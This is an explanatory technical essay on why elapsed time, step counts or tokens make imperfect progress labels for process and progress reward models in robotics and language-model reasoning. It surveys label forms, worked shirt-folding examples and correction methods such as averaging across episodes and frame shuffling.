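# Elapsed Time and Effort as Measures of Task Progress in Step-Level Supervision

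## What is step-level supervision, and why is progress so often read off a clock?

Step-level supervision trains AI systems by giving feedback on the intermediate steps of a task as well as the final result. For example, a robot might be handling a garment, a language model writing out a solution to a mathematics problem, or a software agent clicking through a website. People cannot grade every step by hand, so developers train a second model to score the steps, and that model needs examples labeled with how far the task has advanced. The easiest label to obtain is a count of time or effort, such as seconds elapsed, actions taken, or tokens written (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and produce).

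Such a count can differ from actual progress on the task. Suppose a robot spends 100 seconds folding a shirt, and just before second 60 a sleeve slips out of its gripper and the fold comes open. At second 60 the job is 60% complete by elapsed time, but perhaps 30% complete by the state of the cloth, which was further along fifteen seconds earlier. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi et al., 2026) shows a real recording of this kind, in which a robot smooths a garment and a slipping grasp puts the wrinkles back while the time-based label keeps rising in a straight line.

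An episode is one complete attempt at a task, recorded step by step; roboticists also call it a trajectory, and people who study reasoning call it a trace. The policy is whatever chooses the actions, such as a robot controller or a language model. Outcome supervision grades an episode only by how it ended. The OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with process supervision, which gives feedback on each step. A final answer does not show where an error occurred, and it can be right even when the reasoning behind it was wrong. An earlier study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), offers the rule of thumb that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and step feedback suits most others. Similarly, in robotics, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*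 (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a signal at the end of an episode cannot separate an action that moved the task forward from one that changed nothing or undid earlier work.

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of an attempt. A progress estimator is narrower in scope. It estimates the fraction of the task already done, or judges whether the last stretch of work moved the task forward. Robotics papers also use the term "progress reward model", so the abbreviation PRM can stand for either "process reward model" or "progress reward model".

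### What one score can mean

A score of 0.7 next to a step could mean that the step is probably correct, that the task is 70% done, or that the attempt has a 70% chance of succeeding from here. Examples where these quantities differ are easy to find.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team distinguish judging whether the current step is correct, which they say a process reward model should do, from predicting eventual success. A solver who makes an arithmetic slip may still reach the right answer, so the chance of success can stay high after a false step. A step can also be correct without making progress, as when a solver restates the problem.

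On the web, it can be hard to say whether a step is correct. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that clicks the wrong button and then repairs the mistake with the back button. It also describes an agent that has to log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the page where the comment belongs, but the task cannot succeed without that step. The robot with the shirt is another example. After it drops a sleeve, less of the task is done, but its chance of finishing may hardly have changed if the controller is good at picking up dropped sleeves.

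In reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards for what it does, the forward-looking quantity is called value. It is the outcome or total reward expected from a state if a given policy continues from there. Value depends on the policy, so the same half-folded shirt has a higher value for a skilled controller than for a clumsy one. Advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average from that state. In written reasoning, where only the final answer earns a reward and each step leads to one predictable next state, advantage reduces to the change in the chance of success across the step. If a model's chance of solving a problem rises from 40% to 60% after it writes a line, that line has an advantage of +0.2.

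Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use "progress" for exactly this change, but others use the words differently. *VICTR* (2026), a robot control method, defines "value" as task progress and explicitly not as expected return, while *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) calls task progress a "popular universal notion of value". This loose usage is common enough that Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, sorted 114 robot methods by what each output represents, because two models can both return numbers between 0 and 1 that represent unrelated things.

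### Why labels are scarce and time is nearly free

Human labels are expensive. For the OpenAI study, Lightman and colleagues had people mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. Robot recordings would need far more. In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 7,000 hours of them, and labelling each second once would take about 25 million judgments. Annotators would also disagree, since there is no standard for whether a smoothed but unfolded shirt is 30% or 50% finished. The robotics survey by Zhang and colleagues describes dense manual labelling as costly, subjective and hard to scale, especially for long tasks that people can complete in several valid ways.

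The deeper obstacle, which money would not remove, is that nobody observes true progress. Zhao and colleagues treat it as a quantity that exists in principle but no algorithm can read. A camera image is often not enough to determine it either. A robot moving several objects into a box looks much the same when picking up the first as when picking up the second, although it has done more of the work by the second.

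Automatic substitutes have drawbacks too. To produce a Monte Carlo label, a model tries to finish the task many times from a given step, and the label is based on how often it succeeds. The Qwen team ran eight completions for every step it labelled. With a physical robot folding a shirt, somebody would have to return the shirt to the same half-folded state before each run.

Time, by contrast, comes with the recording, since every video has timestamps and every transcript has a length. In a successful episode, later moments also tend to be closer to completion. Recordings often continue after the last useful motion, so Huang and colleagues had to determine each clip's completion point before counting back from it, but this is much less work than making millions of judgments. *VICTR* calls elapsed time an imperfect proxy and manual annotation costly at scale; its own labels come from another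 trained model.

### Steps, tokens and seconds

Developers count effort in three units, and something other than progress inflates each of them.

The number of steps in a task depends on how finely someone divides the work. A ten-second reach is 100 steps for a robot that acts ten times a second and 500 for one that acts fifty times a second. A web agent may fill in a form with one action or thirty, depending on whether each keystroke counts. In mathematics, Setlur and colleagues start a new step at every line break, while the Qwen team starts one at every blank line, so the same solution can have twelve steps under the first rule and four under the second. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) notes that a process can be divided into tokens or steps, and that step boundaries are flexible.

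Tokens look more objective, since a program can count them without deciding where a thought ends, but verbosity inflates the count. In a comparison from *OckBench* (2025), cited in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), reasoning models of the same size and similar accuracy differed 3.3-fold in the tokens they used. Differences between tokenizers explain little of such gaps. When *OckBench* ran one set of outputs through several models' tokenizers, the totals varied by at most 10%. Some of the extra tokens are repetition, which sometimes lowers accuracy as well, according to *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025). Many researchers treat token count as a direct proxy for the computation a model uses, as *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) notes. That is reasonable, but a model can use a lot of computation without getting closer to an answer, for example by repeating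 the same failed idea four times.

Wall-clock time depends on many things besides progress on the task. Human operators who steer robots for training recordings move at different speeds, pause for different lengths of time and recover from mistakes by different routes. A faster chip produces the same tokens in less time. Response times also differ between models, by a factor of five in the same comparison that showed a 3.3-fold gap in tokens. For a web agent, a page that takes eight seconds to load adds eight seconds to the elapsed time without advancing the task.

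Any of these counts can become a label in three forms.

- Normalized time is t/T, the position of a step divided by the length of the episode. At second 60 of the 100-second episode it is 0.6. de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues (2023), in *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?*, define the completion of a filmed activity this way, as frame number over total frames. Since T is unknown until the episode ends, the label exists only in hindsight, and a model has to estimate it from what it has seen so far.
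- Time remaining is the number of steps, tokens or seconds left until the episode ended, here 40 seconds. Huang and colleagues keep it in seconds. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, count steps to success and rescale them by the longest duration for the task, so that −1 is far from done and 0 is finished.
- The signed offset is the time from one observation to another in the same episode, negative when the order is reversed. From second 45 to second 60 it is +15 seconds, and from second 60 to second 45 it is −15. For frames u and v in a video of T frames, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, use (v − u)/(T − 1), which runs from −1 to 1.

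Dividing by episode length cancels any uniform change in timing. If a camera records twice as many frames per second, t and T both double and t/T stays the same, whereas a count of frames remaining doubles. An operator who works at half speed throughout also leaves normalized time unchanged but doubles the seconds remaining. Uneven changes do not cancel, so a long pause in the middle shifts t/T for every frame around it. None of these time-based labels reflects the slip. The offset from second 45 to second 60 is positive even though the shirt was better folded at second 45. The alternative is a state-based label, which a program or a person computes from what is true of the task now, such as the subgoals already met or the chance of success.

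### From frame order to robot training

Learning from the order of video frames began as a way to train vision models rather than to measure progress. In *Shuffle and Learn*, Misra, Zitnick and Hebert (2016) trained a neural network to decide whether three video frames were in the right order. They described the supervision as "free", and the trained network was a better starting point for recognizing human actions than an untrained one. Because two frames of a hand and a coffee cup do not show whether the person is lifting the cup or putting it down, they used three frames and counted a sequence played backwards as correctly ordered. Their label therefore did not indicate the direction of time.

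Liu and colleagues trace a series of methods from 2018 onward. The first learned image representations in which frames close in time lie close together. Later ones learned the distance from a frame to a goal image, and then which of two neighbouring frames came later. Meanwhile, video researchers tried to predict directly how complete a task was. Some estimated how much of a surgery remained, which helps hospitals allocate staff and rooms, though de Boer and colleagues found that trained models struggled to beat a simple frame counter.

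Robotics researchers used the same signal as a reward. In *PROGRESSOR*, Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to estimate where a frame falls between a starting image and a goal image, explicitly assuming that experts advance steadily toward the goal. By late 2025, Amin and colleagues were training laundry-folding robots using a value model trained to predict the number of steps remaining until success. The 7,000-hour corpus followed in 2026.

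### What the labels are for

Once a model can score the steps of an episode, developers use the scores for several purposes, and a wrong score does more harm for some than for others.

The least demanding use of step-level supervision is filtering data. A team with thousands of recordings drops the stretches where the work went badly and trains the policy on the rest. This requires only a rough ranking, as does picking the best of several finished attempts.

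Weighting training examples keeps the poor stretches in the data but changes their influence. Amin and colleagues train on everything, label each example by whether its action had a high advantage, and ask the robot for high-advantage behaviour at deployment. Zhao and colleagues do the same, but use the change in a progress score instead of advantage and mark the top 20% of frames as positive. With either method, a labelling error can mark a fumble as an action to imitate.

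A score must meet a stricter standard when it is used to reward a policy than when it is used to select among candidates. Liu and colleagues reward the robot at each step according to the predicted offset between one frame and the next, and add a bonus for success. As Liang and colleagues point out, selection needs only the order of the candidates, while a policy optimizes against its reward. The policy is therefore rewarded for any behaviour that raises the score, even if it doesn't advance the task.

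A robot can also use a progress score to decide when to stop. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), a robot system predicts the number of steps to its goal, earns reward as that number falls, and in real-world runs ends the episode when the prediction indicates success. If the prediction is wrong, the robot can stop before the task is done.

Finally, scores inform the people overseeing the system. Lightman and colleagues wrote that step-level feedback has safety advantages, including that it is easier for humans to interpret and rewards reasoning they approve of. In robotics, Liang and colleagues describe a system that uses a reward model to decide when to call a human for help. If that model has learned to track elapsed time instead of progress, its score keeps rising while the robot undoes its own work, and the system doesn't call for help.

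## When is elapsed time a correct label, and what goes wrong when it is not?

Elapsed time is a correct label when a task advances at a constant rate. If a robot packs eight identical cubes into a box at ten seconds each, at second 40 it has packed four, so half the time has passed and half the task is done. Few tasks are this regular. A robot folding a shirt works faster on some parts than on others and sometimes undoes its own work, so elapsed time mislabels its progress.

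### Normalized time as a measurement with error

Zhao and colleagues write g for normalized time, t/T, and p for the unobservable true progress of the task, which depends only on the physical state. When the same state turns up in several episodes, its label in episode e is

g = p + ε_e

where ε_e is a timing error specific to that episode. A timestamp is then like a reading from an instrument that is off by a different amount in every episode.

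Two invented episodes of shirt folding, with p defined at every step, show how large the error can get. In episode A, the robot takes 8 steps and completes a quarter of the task every two steps. Episode B begins the same way, reaching 0.5 at step 4, but then the fold slips, and by step 6 p is back at 0.25. The robot stalls until step 10, regains 0.5 at step 12, and finishes at step 16.

| Step | Progress in A | Label in A | Progress in B | Label in B | Error in B |
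|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | +0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| 10 | – | – | 0.25 | 0.625 | +0.375 |
| 12 | – | – | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 14 | – | – | 0.75 | 0.875 | +0.125 |
| 16 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The label is exact throughout A. Of the steps listed for B, it is right only at the start and the finish. The half-done shirt appears three times, labeled 0.5 at step 4 of A, 0.25 at step 4 of B and 0.75 at step 12 of B.

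### Equal credit for every action

To judge whether an action helped, many training methods look at how much the label changes over the next few steps. For normalized time, the change over H steps is

(t + H)/T − t/T = H/T

The step number t cancels, so every action in an episode gets the same credit. With H = 2, each stretch of work in B scores 2/16, or +0.125, including the slip between steps 4 and 6, the stall, and the careful work at the end. No stretch can score below zero, because t only increases. When fewer than H steps remain in an episode, Zhao and colleagues rescale the change to the full horizon, but with raw time labels the result is still H/T.

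Scores differ only when the episode length T differs. In both episodes, the robot brings the shirt from 0 to 0.25 in the first two steps, using the same motions. Those steps score 0.25 in A but 0.125 in B, because a later slip made B longer.

Suppose a team ranks all its frames by this score and marks the top 20% as examples to imitate. All the frames in an episode have the same score, so the ranking only orders episodes by speed. The team marks every frame of the shortest episodes, including the fumbles, and none from the others.

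Filtering out slow demonstrations can help. In *WARP-RM*, Yu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to fold T-shirts by plain imitation of human-operated demonstrations. With demonstrations of at most 60 seconds, the robot folded 20 shirts out of 20. Raising the limit to 90 seconds reduced this to 2 out of 20, and with a limit of 120 seconds it folded none. The slower demonstrations evidently contained more behaviour that the robot should not copy. But H/T cannot identify the good seconds of a slow demonstration or the fumble in a quick one, which is the reason to score individual steps.

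### One state, many labels

Elapsed-time labels can also rank states from different episodes in the wrong order. In the example, a quarter-done shirt at step 10 of B is labeled 0.625, higher than the 0.5 for a half-done shirt in A. Yu and colleagues argue that such mismatches add noise to any model trained on a common scale from 0 to 1.

Normalized time, t/T, also misstates progress when part of the task is already done at the start of an episode, because it always starts at 0. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) recorded a robot that centres a parcel, flips it to expose its label, pushes it away and returns to its initial pose. A parcel that is already centred with its label facing up needs only the last two stages, but its t/T still starts at 0.

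Time remaining handles this case better because an easy start has fewer seconds left. Zhong and Lee (2026), in *Progress Predicts Policy*, trained robots with both kinds of label. They used normalized time for placing a bun in a steamer. For flipping and orienting a doll that starts in a random pose, they used time remaining divided by a fixed unit, so a doll that needs only a small turn starts with a label closer to zero than one lying face down.

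Normalized time also depends on what happens later. Episodes A and B are identical up to step 4, but their labels differ as early as step 2. If the robot in B had stalled for eight more steps just before finishing, T would have been 24, and the label of the half-done shirt at step 4 would have dropped from 0.25 to 0.17. A model could not predict which of these labels applies from what is visible at step 4. De Boer and colleagues mention burnt pancakes and delays in surgery as unexpected developments that make such predictions difficult. Their cooking recordings vary widely in length, and a few are very long.

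### What averaging removes, and what it leaves

Averaging the labels for the same state across episodes removes much of this error. At the even steps of A and B, the half-done shirt has the labels 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75, which average 0.5. The quarter-done shirt has the labels 0.25, 0.125, 0.375, 0.5 and 0.625, which average 0.375. If each state's mean becomes its new label, the slip's score changes from +0.125 to 0.375 − 0.5 = −0.125, and the stall scores zero.

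Zhao and colleagues built a correction method on this idea. A trained model can also do some of the averaging without any special method, because the prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean label of all the frames the model cannot tell apart. If its only input is the state of the shirt, it will predict about 0.5 for every half-done shirt and about 0.375 for every quarter-done one. The model's score can therefore drop after a slip, even though the time labels it was trained on never decrease within an episode.

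The new label for the quarter-done shirt is still wrong, though, since 0.375 is not 0.25. One can split the timing error for a state s into two parts:

ε_e(s) = b(s) + n_e(s)

Here b(s) is the bias, the mean error for that state over all the episodes one might record, and n_e(s) is the noise, episode e's deviation from that mean. Averaging over N independent episodes shrinks the typical size of the noise by a factor of √N but does not change the bias.

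Four of the five quarter-done labels come from B, because the shirt spent so long in that state there. These four labels are not independent, since one stall inflates several of them. To give each episode equal weight, we first average B's four labels, which gives 0.406, and then average that with A's 0.25. The result, 0.328, is closer to the truth. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that neighbouring frames have correlated errors, and they let each episode contribute at most one label to an average.

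The remaining error of 0.078 would average out over more episodes if the robot stalled by accident, but not if most operators get stuck at the same point, because the error is then a bias. In the extreme case, operators move at different speeds but all spend half of the episode on the last quarter of the task, such as straightening the collar. A shirt that is three-quarters done is then labeled 0.5 in every recording, which is 0.25 too low, and adding more episodes would not reduce that error.

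This kind of bias preserves the order of the states, so it is acceptable for a team that only wants to know which of two shirts is further along. But it distorts the distances between states. The final quarter of the task would count as much as the first three quarters together.

Averaging can also do harm when a model treats two different states as one. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot's hand reaching for a drawer, then withdrawing after putting an object inside. The two images look the same, but the robot has four steps left in the first and one in the second. A model that sees only one image at a time will learn to predict 2.5 steps for both. Wang and colleagues make the general point that squared-error training merges several plausible stages into an intermediate value that matches none of them.

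*ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit on this kind of error for any model that sees only the instruction and the current frame. If two equally common frames look alike, the average error on them is at least half the gap in their true progress. For example, a robot that has to press a button eight times has done 0.125 of the task after the first press and 0.875 after the seventh, but the scene may look identical. Any single score a model gives that scene will be off by at least 0.375 on average.

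### Time remaining as a value

The same averaging works for time remaining. The half-done shirt has 4 steps left in A, and 12 and then 4 in B, for a mean of 6.67. The quarter-done shirt has 6 steps left in A, and 14, 10, 8 and 6 in B, for a mean of 8.8. In B's raw labels, the slip looks like progress because the count falls from 12 to 10. After averaging, the slip adds 2.13 steps to the time remaining.

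These averages have a definite meaning in reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy pays a cost of one for every step until the task is done. Its total reward from any point onward is then minus the number of steps it still takes, and value is the expected total. So

V(s) = −(expected steps remaining from s)

for the policy that produced the episodes. Two episodes give only a crude estimate, but with enough data the average time remaining from a state is minus the value of that state. No assumption about steady progress is necessary, because slips and stalls simply count toward how long the policy takes.

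Robot researchers have used this quantity since at least 2019, when *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* trained policies on the number of steps a policy takes to get from one state to another. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* uses the identity above to explain why a drop in predicted steps remaining is a sensible reward. In one of its examples, one robot arm holds a socket and the other inserts a peg. The predicted steps remaining rose when the robot dropped the peg, stayed high when it picked the peg up at an angle unsuitable for insertion, and fell once it had dropped the peg again and could regrasp it properly, even though every training label had counted steadily down to the goal. This is a selected episode, so it shows that a model can learn to register setbacks from time labels, but not how often it does.

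Liu and colleagues prove that even the raw labels are correct when the same action always has the same effect, the model can see everything relevant, and the expert always takes the fastest route. Under those conditions, the number of steps remaining in a single recording equals the fewest steps anyone would need. Of Episodes A and B, only A could be such a recording.

In all other cases the label, like any value, depends on the policy. Suppose operators take 70 seconds to flatten a shirt and 30 seconds to fold it, so 30% of the time remains once the shirt is flat. If a new controller flattens the shirt in 10 seconds and still takes 30 seconds to fold it, 75% of its time remains at the same point. A similar shift occurs in Amin and colleagues' value model, which first learns from human demonstrations. As they add the robot's own attempts, the model's predictions move toward a mixture of human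 and robot performance. The 2019 work on dynamical distances includes a proof that, in a deterministic world, a policy trained repeatedly on its own estimates takes the shortest path once it stops changing, but a fixed set of demonstrations does not go through this process.

Slow stages also count as large ones. In the example, the average steps remaining at the five levels of progress are 12, 8.8, 6.67, 2 and 0, so four equal quarters of the task count as 3.2, 2.1, 4.7 and 2 steps. The third quarter is largest because a half-done shirt slipped back on one of three occasions, which raised the average steps remaining at the halfway point.

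Whether this is an error depends on how the label will be used. One of Amin and colleagues' tasks was making espresso, where the robot has little to do while the coffee runs into the cup. The time remaining falls during that wait, and a café planning its orders would want the label to fall with it. But a team looking for robot movements worth imitating would not want to give the waiting the same credit as tamping the coffee.

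Finally, an average over successful episodes leaves out failed attempts. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) defines the distance between two states as the expected number of steps given that the policy visited both in the same episode. Suppose a risky grasp completes the task in 3 steps one time in ten and otherwise fails, while a safe grasp always takes 6 steps. By this definition, the risky grasp is closer to the goal. Amin and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a large penalty at the end of each failed episode. With a penalty of 100, and ignoring the steps before a failure, the risky grasp has a value of about −90 and the safe one has a value of −6.

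### When a model can see the clock

Averaging corrects the labels only if the model must give all half-done shirts the same prediction. A model that also receives the step number can split them into groups, and the best prediction is then the mean label within each group. At step 4 the shirt is half done in both episodes, and the mean label is 0.375. At step 6 a quarter-done shirt occurs only in B, where its label is also 0.375. The two predictions are equal, so the slip scores zero and the correction is lost. If the input also identifies the episode, perhaps through the colour of the shirt, the model can reproduce the raw labels exactly.

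| What the model can see | Change in predicted t/T across the slip | Change in predicted steps remaining across the slip |
|---|---|---|
| State of the shirt | 0.5 to 0.375 (−0.125) | 6.67 to 8.8 (+2.13) |
| State and step number | 0.375 to 0.375 (0) | 8 to 10 (+2) |
| State, step number and episode | 0.25 to 0.375 (+0.125) | 12 to 10 (−2) |

Zhao and colleagues warn of this kind of learning, in which a model explains differences between labels by appearance, texture or execution speed.

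More data does not solve the problem for normalized time. At step t, with R steps remaining, the label is t/(t + R). If the state is the same, and R is therefore the same, the label still increases with t. With four steps left, it is 0.5 at step 4 and 0.75 at step 12. Both labels are correct as normalized time, so a model that has access to t will learn to use it.

Time remaining is more robust in this respect. If what happens next depends only on the current state, the step number adds no information about R, and using it would not improve the predictions of a model with enough data. But real datasets are smaller and cameras miss part of the state, so in practice the step number still helps a model fit its training labels. In the two-episode example, a model given the step number would count the stall from step 6 to step 10 as four steps of progress.

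Removing the step number from the input doesn't prevent a model with memory from relying on elapsed time, because it can count frames. De Boer and colleagues replaced every video frame with random noise and trained recurrent networks, which carry information from frame to frame, on the result. The networks could use only the number of frames so far, yet they did about as well as a frame counter that predicts the average progress at each frame number. On two of three datasets, the two main recurrent models were at least as accurate with noise as with the real video.

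Robot policies can also learn from demonstrations to use elapsed time as a measure of progress. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, tested policies with a memory of 32 earlier frames, spaced evenly over the episode and stamped with their time steps. In one simulated task, the robot must put a cube on a target a given number of times and then press a button. In another, it must carry the cube back and forth between two targets. In the demonstrations, elapsed time alone correctly predicted the number of completed repetitions 89% of the time on the first task and 80% on the second.

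Zhang and An then made the robot pause twice for five seconds. Success fell from 47 to 16 episodes out of 50 on the first task and from 44 to 10 on the second, mostly because the robot pressed the button too early. When the robot's memory left out the frames from the pauses, success returned almost to normal. They also tested the first task without pauses but with the time stamps multiplied by 1.5. Success fell to 18, and every failure was an early press. Pauses still hurt a policy trained without time stamps, cutting its success to 21 and 14 out of 50 on the two tasks, because the frames from a pause take up room in the memory.

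These policies were trained to imitate actions, without progress labels, so the experiment does not measure how progress models behave. It does show how easily a network learns to track elapsed time from demonstrations with a steady pace, and that removing the time stamps is not enough to prevent this.

For the drawer and the eight button presses, a model needs some history to determine how far the task has progressed, and Liu and colleagues propose giving it a window of past frames. But a longer history also makes elapsed time easier to estimate. ReWiND, a reward model described in Liang and colleagues' survey, partly addresses this by marking the position of only the first frame, so that the network cannot infer progress from the positions of later ones.

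Longer histories do not reliably provide the missing information either. Zhang and colleagues, who proved the lower limit for look-alike frames, tested five progress reward models on tasks with such frames, including models that read the entire history. Average errors were between 15.6 and 31.0 points out of 100. When the researchers told the models which part of the task was under way, the errors fell to between 3.4 and 6.7.

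### Conditions for a good time label

Normalized time, t/T, equals true progress at every step only if the task advances at a constant rate, but some uses don't require them to be equal. If the work never goes backwards, t/T puts the frames of an episode in the right order even when the pace varies. If all episodes also start from the same point and slow down and speed up at the same places in the task, each state gets the same label in every episode, so comparisons between episodes are sound even when their overall speeds differ.

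Assigning credit to individual actions is the most demanding use of elapsed time as a label. Within an episode, H/T is correct only when every action deserves the same credit, and then no label is needed to tell the actions apart. Any value raw normalized time has for this purpose therefore comes from averaging across episodes.

Elapsed time is also a correct label only if the episode succeeds. The last frame of any episode has t/T = 1, even if the robot never got the shirt flat. Yu and colleagues stopped their robot trials after 240 seconds and counted unfinished ones as failures. Normalized time would label a shirt still crumpled at second 240 as 100% complete, but with a limit of 480 seconds it would label the same shirt at the same moment as 50% complete. Time remaining until success is undefined for a failed episode. Amin and colleagues replace it with a penalty, a number they chose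 to keep the values of failed episodes low.

Successful episodes can still contain setbacks. Liang and colleagues write that equating achievement with elapsed time "holds on successful demonstrations", which overstates the case. Every episode that Wang and colleagues released ends in success, but some include dropped objects and empty grasps. They marked 18 errors, lasting about 15 seconds in total, in 1,953 recordings of parcel handling, and 400 errors, lasting about 12 minutes in total, in 1,203 recordings of a robot scanning and storing medicine bottles. Many of the bottle recordings show a policy acting on its own while a person stands by to correct it, which makes mistakes more common. The parcel data almost meet the condition of no setbacks, but they do not meet the condition of similar starting points and routes, because some parcels start out centred or with the label up.

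One can check how steady the pace is by predicting the stage of the task from elapsed time alone, as Zhang and An did. On regular demonstrations with three repetitions from two real robot datasets, the prediction was right more than 92% of the time. On broader collections with a less regular pace, it was less accurate but still far better than always guessing the most common stage. A high score means that time is a good label for those recordings, but also that a model can fit the label without looking at the task. Because the demonstrations contain almost no idle stretches, nothing in training corrects this before the robot has to wait for something.

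## Can time labels for robots be repaired without human annotation?

Time labels are worth repairing because they come with every recording of a successful attempt, whatever the task. Huang and colleagues trained on about 3.1 million clips covering more than 220,000 different instructions, and their experiments suggest that this variety matters more than the amount of data. The model's error on unseen tasks kept falling as they added new tasks, but soon stopped falling when they added more recordings of tasks already in the training set. The error was the gap between predicted and recorded time, so the result directly shows only that variety helps a model predict time.

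### Signed offsets between pairs of frames

TimeRewarder, the reward model of Liu and colleagues, keeps time as the label and changes only its form. The model takes two frames from one demonstration, in either order, and predicts the signed offset between them as a fraction of the video's length. Liu and colleagues sample pairs of frames with probability inversely proportional to the gap between them, because the robot's reward during practice is the predicted offset from each frame to the next.

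Training on pairs in both orders lets the model detect setbacks. Among the even steps of the invented episodes A and B, nine pairs have a half-done shirt first and a quarter-done shirt second. Three of them, from B's slip and stall, follow the order of the recording, and their labels average +0.25. The other six are reversed and have negative labels, which brings the average over all nine to −0.11. A model given only the shirt's state would therefore score the slip as a step back. If trained on forward pairs alone, it would predict +0.25 and reward the slip. When Liu and colleagues removed the reversed pairs, performance dropped sharply on two tasks in which the robot often fails to grasp an object, because the model counted failed grasps as partial success.

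Liu and colleagues tested TimeRewarder on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems such as opening a drawer or dropping a ball into a basket. The model learned each task from 100 videos, and the robot then practised for 200,000 steps. It succeeded nearly every time on nine of the ten tasks. On nine tasks it also did better than a robot trained with Meta-World's own hand-written reward. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hand-written rewards give too little feedback before the arm touches the object.

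Two features of the set-up helped. A scripted controller produced the demonstrations without a person's hesitation or fumbling, so normalized time was probably close to correct. The robot also received a bonus for succeeding, which Liu and colleagues set at ten times the largest offset-based reward from its first 100 attempts. With the same amount of practice but no bonus, the robot completed parts of the tasks but never a whole one.

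Liu and colleagues also tried a model that predicts normalized time from a single frame. It did worse than the model that compares pairs of frames, which is some evidence that signed offsets are better for rewarding individual actions. On three tasks, they combined one robot demonstration with 20 unlabelled videos of people doing the task by hand. Success was low with either source alone but rose substantially with both.

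### Hiding the clock

When people record the demonstrations, the pace varies more, and a model can learn to predict the label from the order of the frames while ignoring the task.

Generative Value Learning (GVL), the method in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, shows this tendency in a model that has had no training on progress labels. GVL asks Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose vision-language model, to give a completion percentage for each of 30 frames from a video. When the frames were in order, the model tended to return steadily rising percentages however well or badly the robot was doing. One possible reason is that such models are trained on videos in chronological order and learn to treat the order as a cue. GVL therefore shuffles the frames but still tells the model which frame came first, because many videos make equal sense in reverse. Without that information,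 frames of a robot opening a drawer could also show it closing the drawer.

The same work introduced value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between a model's scores and the time order of the frames. A VOC of 1 means the scores rise throughout the video, and −1 means they fall throughout. On 1,000 recordings from 50 robot datasets, GVL's VOC scores were mostly well above zero, which shows that the model can recover the order of shuffled frames. But VOC treats time order as correct even when the robot loses progress, so it cannot show whether the model would detect a setback. Liu and colleagues found GVL's outputs too inconsistent to make a good reward.

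*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained its own model on normalized time and used two methods to keep it from simply counting frames. The first was to mark the position of only the first frame, which helps the model tell a push from a pull. The second was to rewind videos during training. From a ten-frame video of a robot picking up a cup, for example, the model might see frames 1 to 6 and then frames 5, 4 and 3. The labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and fall back to 0.3, so the model cannot get the final label by counting the nine frames it has seen. The rewound part also looks somewhat like a robot putting down or dropping the cup, which gives the model examples of lost progress without anyone recording failures.

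Neither measure corrects the original labels. If a sleeve slips in a recording, the label still rises during the slip. If the rewound part includes the slip, the label falls while the shirt appears to get better.

Huang and colleagues measured how much it matters to hide timing cues from their model, RynnValue. In training, they show it eight frames taken at irregular intervals and often out of order. They then tested whether it could rank attempts at a task by quality, using 976 recordings from six datasets outside the training data. The score was Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. The full model scored 0.704, or about 85% of pairs correct if there are no ties. Without shuffling it scored 0.159, or about 58%, and with shuffling but regular intervals it scored 0.207. All three versions had timestamps as their labels, so the difference came from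 whether the model could use the order or spacing of the frames to predict them.

A model's own earlier predictions can also serve as a clock. GVL shows them to the model to keep its answers consistent, but Huang and colleagues found that a model in training can use them to continue a smooth curve and ignore the new frame. Blocking access to them during training raised the ranking score from 0.611 to 0.704, and restoring access at test time improved the ranking further.

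### Averaging across episodes

UR-VC, the method of Zhao and colleagues, applies the averaging described earlier to the labels themselves, before any model trains on them. For each frame, the algorithm has four steps:

1. A pretrained vision model, SigLIP-2, converts the image into a vector called an embedding. The similarity between two images is then a single number, at most 1.
2. In every other episode, the algorithm selects the frames whose normalized time is within 0.3 of this frame's.
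3. Among these, it keeps the one most similar frame from each episode, and drops that frame too if the similarity is below 0.90.
4. The new label is the mean normalized time of the frames it has kept. If there are none, the old label stays.

For example, a frame just after a slip might have a normalized time of 0.60. If its matches in three other episodes are at 0.35, 0.42 and 0.55, its new label is 0.44.

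The time band prevents matches between frames that look alike but come from opposite ends of the task. It also stops any label from moving by more than 0.3, which is too little to correct labels after a long stall. In the invented episode B, the quarter-done shirt at step 10 has a label of 0.625. The shirt at the same stage in episode A has the correct label, 0.25, but that is outside the band. Even with thousands of other episodes, the algorithm could not bring B's label below 0.325.

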